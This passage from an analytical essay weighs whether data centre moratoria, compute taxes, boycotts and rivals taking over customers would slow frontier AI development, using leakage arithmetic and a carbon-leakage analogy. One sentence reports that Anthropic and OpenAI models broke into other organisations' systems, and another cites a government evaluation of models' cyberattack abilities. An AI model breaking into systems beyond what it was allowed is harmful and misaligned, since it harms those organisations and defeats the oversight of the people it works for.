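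In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. The regulator resumed normal permitting eight weeks later, on 16 November, and soon gave SpaceX a permit for a $24 billion project. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93 per cent of the 465 projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions by then. ERCOT plans to publish its findings on 10 December and discuss them with the utility commission a week later.

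The pause had large exceptions. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) notes that it might not apply in about 50 counties outside the ERCOT region, or to data centres that generate all their own electricity. The pause also did not affect existing construction. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus, which OpenAI uses, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two began running around 1 November, during the pause.

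A few months without approvals therefore probably did not reduce developers' compute in 2026. The effect would come later, when the delayed projects were due to open. It could grow, because Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, has promised a new pause after she takes office in January, lasting until legislators pass stricter rules.

### Bans in other states and towns

In July, New York became the first state with a moratorium when its governor paused new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that data centres and other large users were requesting more than 12 gigawatts there. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in December.

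Maine's legislature passed a data centre moratorium in April (described in Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a data centre planned at the site of a closed mill. Oregon's governor has since asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

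More states may follow in 2027. New Mexico's next governor, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large new projects on her first day, and legislators are considering an 18-month moratorium, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The state is home to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, so a pause could affect a frontier developer if it covers later parts of the campus. Arizona's Democrats also want a moratorium. But Arizona had already approved tax breaks for 107 data centre applications before a three-year suspension of the breaks began, according to Boan, in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*.

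Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that more than 300 towns, cities and counties have bans or moratoria on data centers. Many are short, such as the 90-day moratorium that Denton, Texas, approved in December. Local governments choose temporary pauses partly because courts would almost certainly overturn a permanent ban on a legal use of land, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Legal challenges can also end temporary bans. Hill County, Texas, withdrew a one-year ban after a developer sued.

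### How much capacity is really lost?

No published count shows whether companies built the cancelled projects somewhere else. The projects' total capacity is also uncertain. Heatmap Pro found that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). For 2026, Heatmap Pro published only a dollar figure, $260 billion. A one-gigawatt data centre costs very roughly $15 billion without its chips and other computing equipment and $50 billion with them, so that figure could represent 5 to 17 gigawatts.

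The lost capacity is then:

*capacity lost = capacity cancelled × share that companies would have built × share they don't build elsewhere*

Suppose opponents stopped 10 gigawatts of planned data centres, companies would have built half of that, and they moved half of what they would have built elsewhere in the country. The country would lose 2.5 gigawatts. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to grow from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. At that rate, the loss would equal about seven weeks of growth. Both shares are guesses, and if only a tenth of the stopped capacity would have been built and could not be moved, the loss would be under three weeks of growth.

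Moving data centre projects elsewhere is getting harder. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that residents have disrupted about $42 billion of projects in Europe, and that Denmark has passed a law that could put data centres last in the queue for electricity. Banks now also check for local support before they lend, which could stop projects that are never counted as blocked.

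Some companies avoid the grid by generating their own power. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre used 59 gas turbines without permits, and Amazon has permission for a gas plant with 35 turbines. Chevron is building a plant for Microsoft that doesn't connect to the grid.

AI companies can afford higher electricity prices because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $530 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. If its computing equipment costs $35 billion and lasts five years, and its buildings cost $15 billion and last fifteen, together they cost $8 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would then raise the total annual cost by only about 6 per cent. But a data centre that is refused a grid connection has no power at any price, unless its owner can build a power station.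 Opponents can block that too, and pollution from gas turbines gives them another reason to try.

### What would a 10 per cent tax on compute do?

Most people who propose taxing AI want to raise money, not slow AI development. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine taxes on compute and tokens in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* because governments would lose much of their income if AI replaced human workers. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies could pay the government about 3 per cent of their revenue from each use of a model.

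States could tax compute by ending their existing tax breaks. Many don't charge sales tax on data centre equipment, and some Texas legislators now want to remove their state's tax breaks for data centres, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing over a year, so a 10 per cent tax would cost it about $7.1 billion, less than 3 per cent of its savings after the November listing. Under its contracts, it could hardly buy less in the first year. The table shows what might happen to later orders, assuming that compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

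| Response | Compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays the tax from savings | None | None |
| It buys slightly less (elasticity of 0.3) | 2.8% | about 8 days |
| It keeps its total spending the same (elasticity of 1) | 9.1% | 25 days |
| It drops products that no longer pay (elasticity of 1.5) | 13% | 5 weeks |
| For comparison, a law takes away a tenth of its compute | 10% | 4 weeks |

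If every developer had to pay the tax, suppliers might end up paying much of it. While Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, the tax wouldn't reduce the number that reach developers. Buyers would offer less before tax, and Nvidia could accept the lower price because it keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after the cost of making its products. A tax in only one country could instead push data centres abroad.

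A tax on AI use might speed up research. Amodei's 3 per cent tax would cost Anthropic about $2 billion a year. If Anthropic raised its prices to cover this and customers used Claude less, it would have more chips free for experiments. A tax on research compute alone would avoid this problem, but Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for research and for serving customers, so tax inspectors would have to trust its records of how it used them.

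### Shortages nobody planned

AI developers have recently faced a shortage of memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory, and from late 2025 they couldn't keep up with demand from data centres. Prices rose steeply. Micron stopped selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. In February 2026, the research firm IDC forecast that smartphone sales would fall by about 13 per cent that year.

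The companies that expected to earn the most from memory chips outbid the others, so the shortage affected phone makers more than AI developers. The high prices also gave manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which will eventually end the shortage. A legal limit on how much memory AI developers could buy would have left them with less and phone makers with more.

Money has helped less with electricity shortages. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked enough finished buildings with power. In February 2026 the research company Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data centres due to open that year could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). As much as 11 gigawatts of planned capacity showed no sign of construction. Sightline blamed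 limited power, scarce grid equipment and local opposition. These causes are hard to separate because a company that can't get a grid connection may also face local opposition.

Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for next year to open on time. If a developer plans to go from one unit of compute to four in a year, but only 60 per cent of the new compute arrives, it ends the year with 2.8 units, about three months behind its plan until the late buildings open. Ordinary building delays could therefore set a developer back longer than a 10 per cent tax would, though a developer that expects delays can order more than it needs.

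## If one developer is slowed, does another take its place?

A boycott of one AI developer probably won't delay the frontier if its customers move to rivals that are only weeks behind. The leading American developers overtake each other every few months, while Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. A boycott could even lead to more capable models slightly sooner, because the rivals would have more money for research. A loss that affects every developer at once could still cause a delay, because nobody would be left to take over the customers.

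### One boycott, four developers

The net slowdown is the research lost at the developer under pressure, minus the research that others add as a result:

*net slowdown = research lost at the target × (1 − leakage)*

Suppose four equal developers each do 100 units of research a year, and research is proportional to revenue. If one of them permanently loses a tenth of its customers to the other three, it does 90 units and the others do 103.3 each, so the total is still 400 and leakage is 100 per cent. If instead all four lose a tenth of their customers because those people stop using AI, each developer does 90 units, the total falls to 360, and leakage is zero.

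The table adds two cases in between. The last column shows when the first of the four developers reaches a given level of capability, using the delay formula for lost compute and assuming compute grows fourfold a year.

| What happens | Research at the target | Research at each rival | Total | Arrival of the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of one developer's customers switch to rivals | 90 | 103.3 | 400 | 9 days early |
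| Half of them switch and half stop using AI | 90 | 101.7 | 395 | 4 days early |
| All of them stop using AI | 90 | 100 | 390 | On time |
| Every developer loses a tenth of its customers | 90 | 90 | 360 | 4 weeks late |

In the second and third cases, total research falls, but frontier development isn't delayed because the three other developers work at least as fast as before.

A boycott of one developer can delay the frontier only if that developer is ahead:

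*delay of the frontier = the smaller of the leader's own delay and (its lead − the time its rivals gain)*

If a boycott moved a tenth of the leading developer's customers to its rivals, the leader would fall four weeks behind its old schedule and the rivals would gain nine days. If the leader had been two weeks ahead, a rival would overtake it and reach each new level of capability about five days later than the leader would have without the boycott. If the leader had been seven weeks ahead, it would stay in front, and the frontier would advance four weeks late.

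### Where do the customers, chips and researchers go?

People who left ChatGPT for Claude kept paying an AI developer, just as drivers who bought another company's electric car instead of a Tesla kept paying an electric carmaker. Businesses can switch even more easily, because most pay Anthropic by use and can move their spending without cancelling anything. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but have recently pushed their staff towards in-house tools. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has risen tenfold since early August.

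Some money leaves frontier development when customers choose a cheaper model. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so a business that moves $100 of work from Claude to Kimi pays about $50. Moonshot may not receive that $50, because other companies can download the model and sell access to it. On Vercel, a platform that sends programmers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

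While chips are scarce, other companies quickly take any that a developer gives up. Anthropic rents many of its chips from SpaceX, which also owns xAI, a rival developer. If Anthropic ended that contract to save money, xAI could train its own models on the same chips. But the rivals also have to serve the customers they gain. If they can't get more chips right away, they may have less compute for research at first, so the nine-day gain in the table could start as a small loss.

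Researchers can also move between developers. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within days and the employees stayed. If they had left, OpenAI's work would have almost stopped, but most of its researchers' knowledge would have moved to Microsoft.

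### How close are the rivals?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the median model has held the lead for about seven weeks. If one of these models had never appeared, a better one would typically have arrived about seven weeks later. The wait could have been longer if the better model came from the same company, or if its makers had learned from the missing one.

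Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months, or 8 points on the index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese gap has probably been shorter than 7 months recently.

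*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cyberattack abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older American models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months in most of 2025.

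AISI warns that these results can't show how far behind the models are at anything else. GLM-5.2 matched American models released before a large jump in ability in April 2026, and Chinese developers may need longer to match that jump. The Decoder reports that in a later test by the British and American governments, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

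Even a four-month gap between American and Chinese developers is much longer than the delay from any boycott so far. If something set every American developer back by four weeks, Chinese developers would still be behind, and the frontier would be delayed by the full four weeks.

### Does a slower leader hold back its followers?

If the leading developer slows down, its followers have less to copy. One way to copy is distillation, or training a model on the answers of another developer's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to TokenFeed.

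The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the American lead over China is about four to eight months, but that Chinese developers would need about a year to close it if American developers stopped. This implies that without new American work to copy, China would progress at a third to two-thirds of its current speed.

If half of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, then when the leader slows by 10 per cent, the follower slows by about 5 per cent, even if it has lost no customers, data or chips. This is a simplified calculation based on a forecast.

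The forecasters also worry about theft. American developers can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race ahead, China might steal a more powerful model almost immediately. If they slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they could end up further ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this argument and writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But slowing only one American developer would do little to slow its followers if they could copy another that was nearly as good.

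### What carbon leakage can tell us

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. If Europe makes its steelworks pay for their carbon emissions, steelworks elsewhere may produce more. Carbon leakage is the increase in emissions abroad as a share of the reduction at home.

In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies of carbon leakage and found that estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, with an average of 14. Some earlier forecasts were much higher. In a model Mustafa Babiker published in 2005, leakage could reach 130 per cent, so that climate policy in rich countries would increase the world's emissions.

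Studies of what companies actually did mostly found even less leakage. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022 from the emissions of multinational companies in different parts of the world. But Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon in their imports from countries without such targets by about 8 per cent.

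These rates are low partly because firms were under little pressure to move. Permits in the EU were cheap for years, and factories that might have moved abroad got many of theirs free. A steelmaker also needs years to build a plant elsewhere, whereas a programmer can switch to another AI model in minutes.

Electricity is a closer comparison, because power stations in neighbouring states can supply the same customers. In 2009, a group of north-eastern US states began to limit power stations' emissions. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff estimated that higher emissions from power stations in nearby states offset about half of the reduction. Where customers can switch between AI developers this easily, leakage is probably closer to half than to the 14 per cent in the climate models, and it may be more than half.

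The comparison with carbon leakage also breaks down in another way. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a climate policy with 50 per cent leakage still achieves half of its intended cut in emissions. In AI, half of the lost research can go unreplaced without delaying the frontier, as the four-developer example shows.

### Would pressure help a less careful developer?

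Some people who want safer AI oppose pressuring the more careful developers, because a less careful rival might take the lead. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is the first to build an extremely powerful AI, and its rival has a 10 per cent chance. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 7.5 per cent. A boycott that lowers the careful developer's chance of being first from 50 to 40 per cent would raise the risk to 8 per cent.

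The boycott could still be worthwhile if it delayed both developers and they used the time for safety research. In this example, the extra research would have to reduce the risk from each by more than a sixteenth. But if the careful developer's customers move to the rival, there is no extra time.

A careful developer that falls behind might also do less useful safety research. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes Anthropic's argument to investors that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer. Amodei also says a leading company can influence others to adopt better practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. He says this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

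The argument depends on knowing which developer is more careful, and the developers are poor judges of this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). That figure alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

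Any company in a race can justify continuing by arguing that a less careful one would take its place. Memorandum, a newsletter, calls this logic coherent but points out that participants in every arms race have used it. If each developer believes it is the careful one, none will slow down.

For anyone who trusts Anthropic more than OpenAI, the argument supports a boycott like QuitGPT, which sends customers from OpenAI to Anthropic. Such a boycott might make AI safer, but it would do little to slow AI development.

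### What developers have said about slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but it can gain by continuing if the others slow down, and it loses by stopping if they continue.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement between competitors to do this might break competition law, and this uncertainty discourages them from cooperating on safety, according to a Lawfare article.

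Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, writing that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He proposed three steps, of which Anthropic would take only the first on its own:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from governments.
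- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators could make the later steps easier, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals are slowing down too. Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk also supported the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back capabilities would mainly delay products.

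Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Anthropic released a new version of Claude Opus ten days after Amodei's essay. In its prospectus, the company tells investors that frequent releases are part of staying at the frontier, and that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that lack similar limits. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, apart from letting in evaluators, Anthropic will pace itself only if the whole industry does. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

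On the day of the listing in November, Amodei made a promise without that condition. According to Hindustan Times, he said "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. Anthropic would decide for itself when it was confident enough, and so far it has never stopped for months while its rivals continued. In his second essay that month, Amodei called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

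A law could slow all American developers at once. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Customers couldn't switch to a faster American developer, and the companies could keep earning money. Its forecasters think such a law could provide at most a year or so of extra time if China didn't slow down too.
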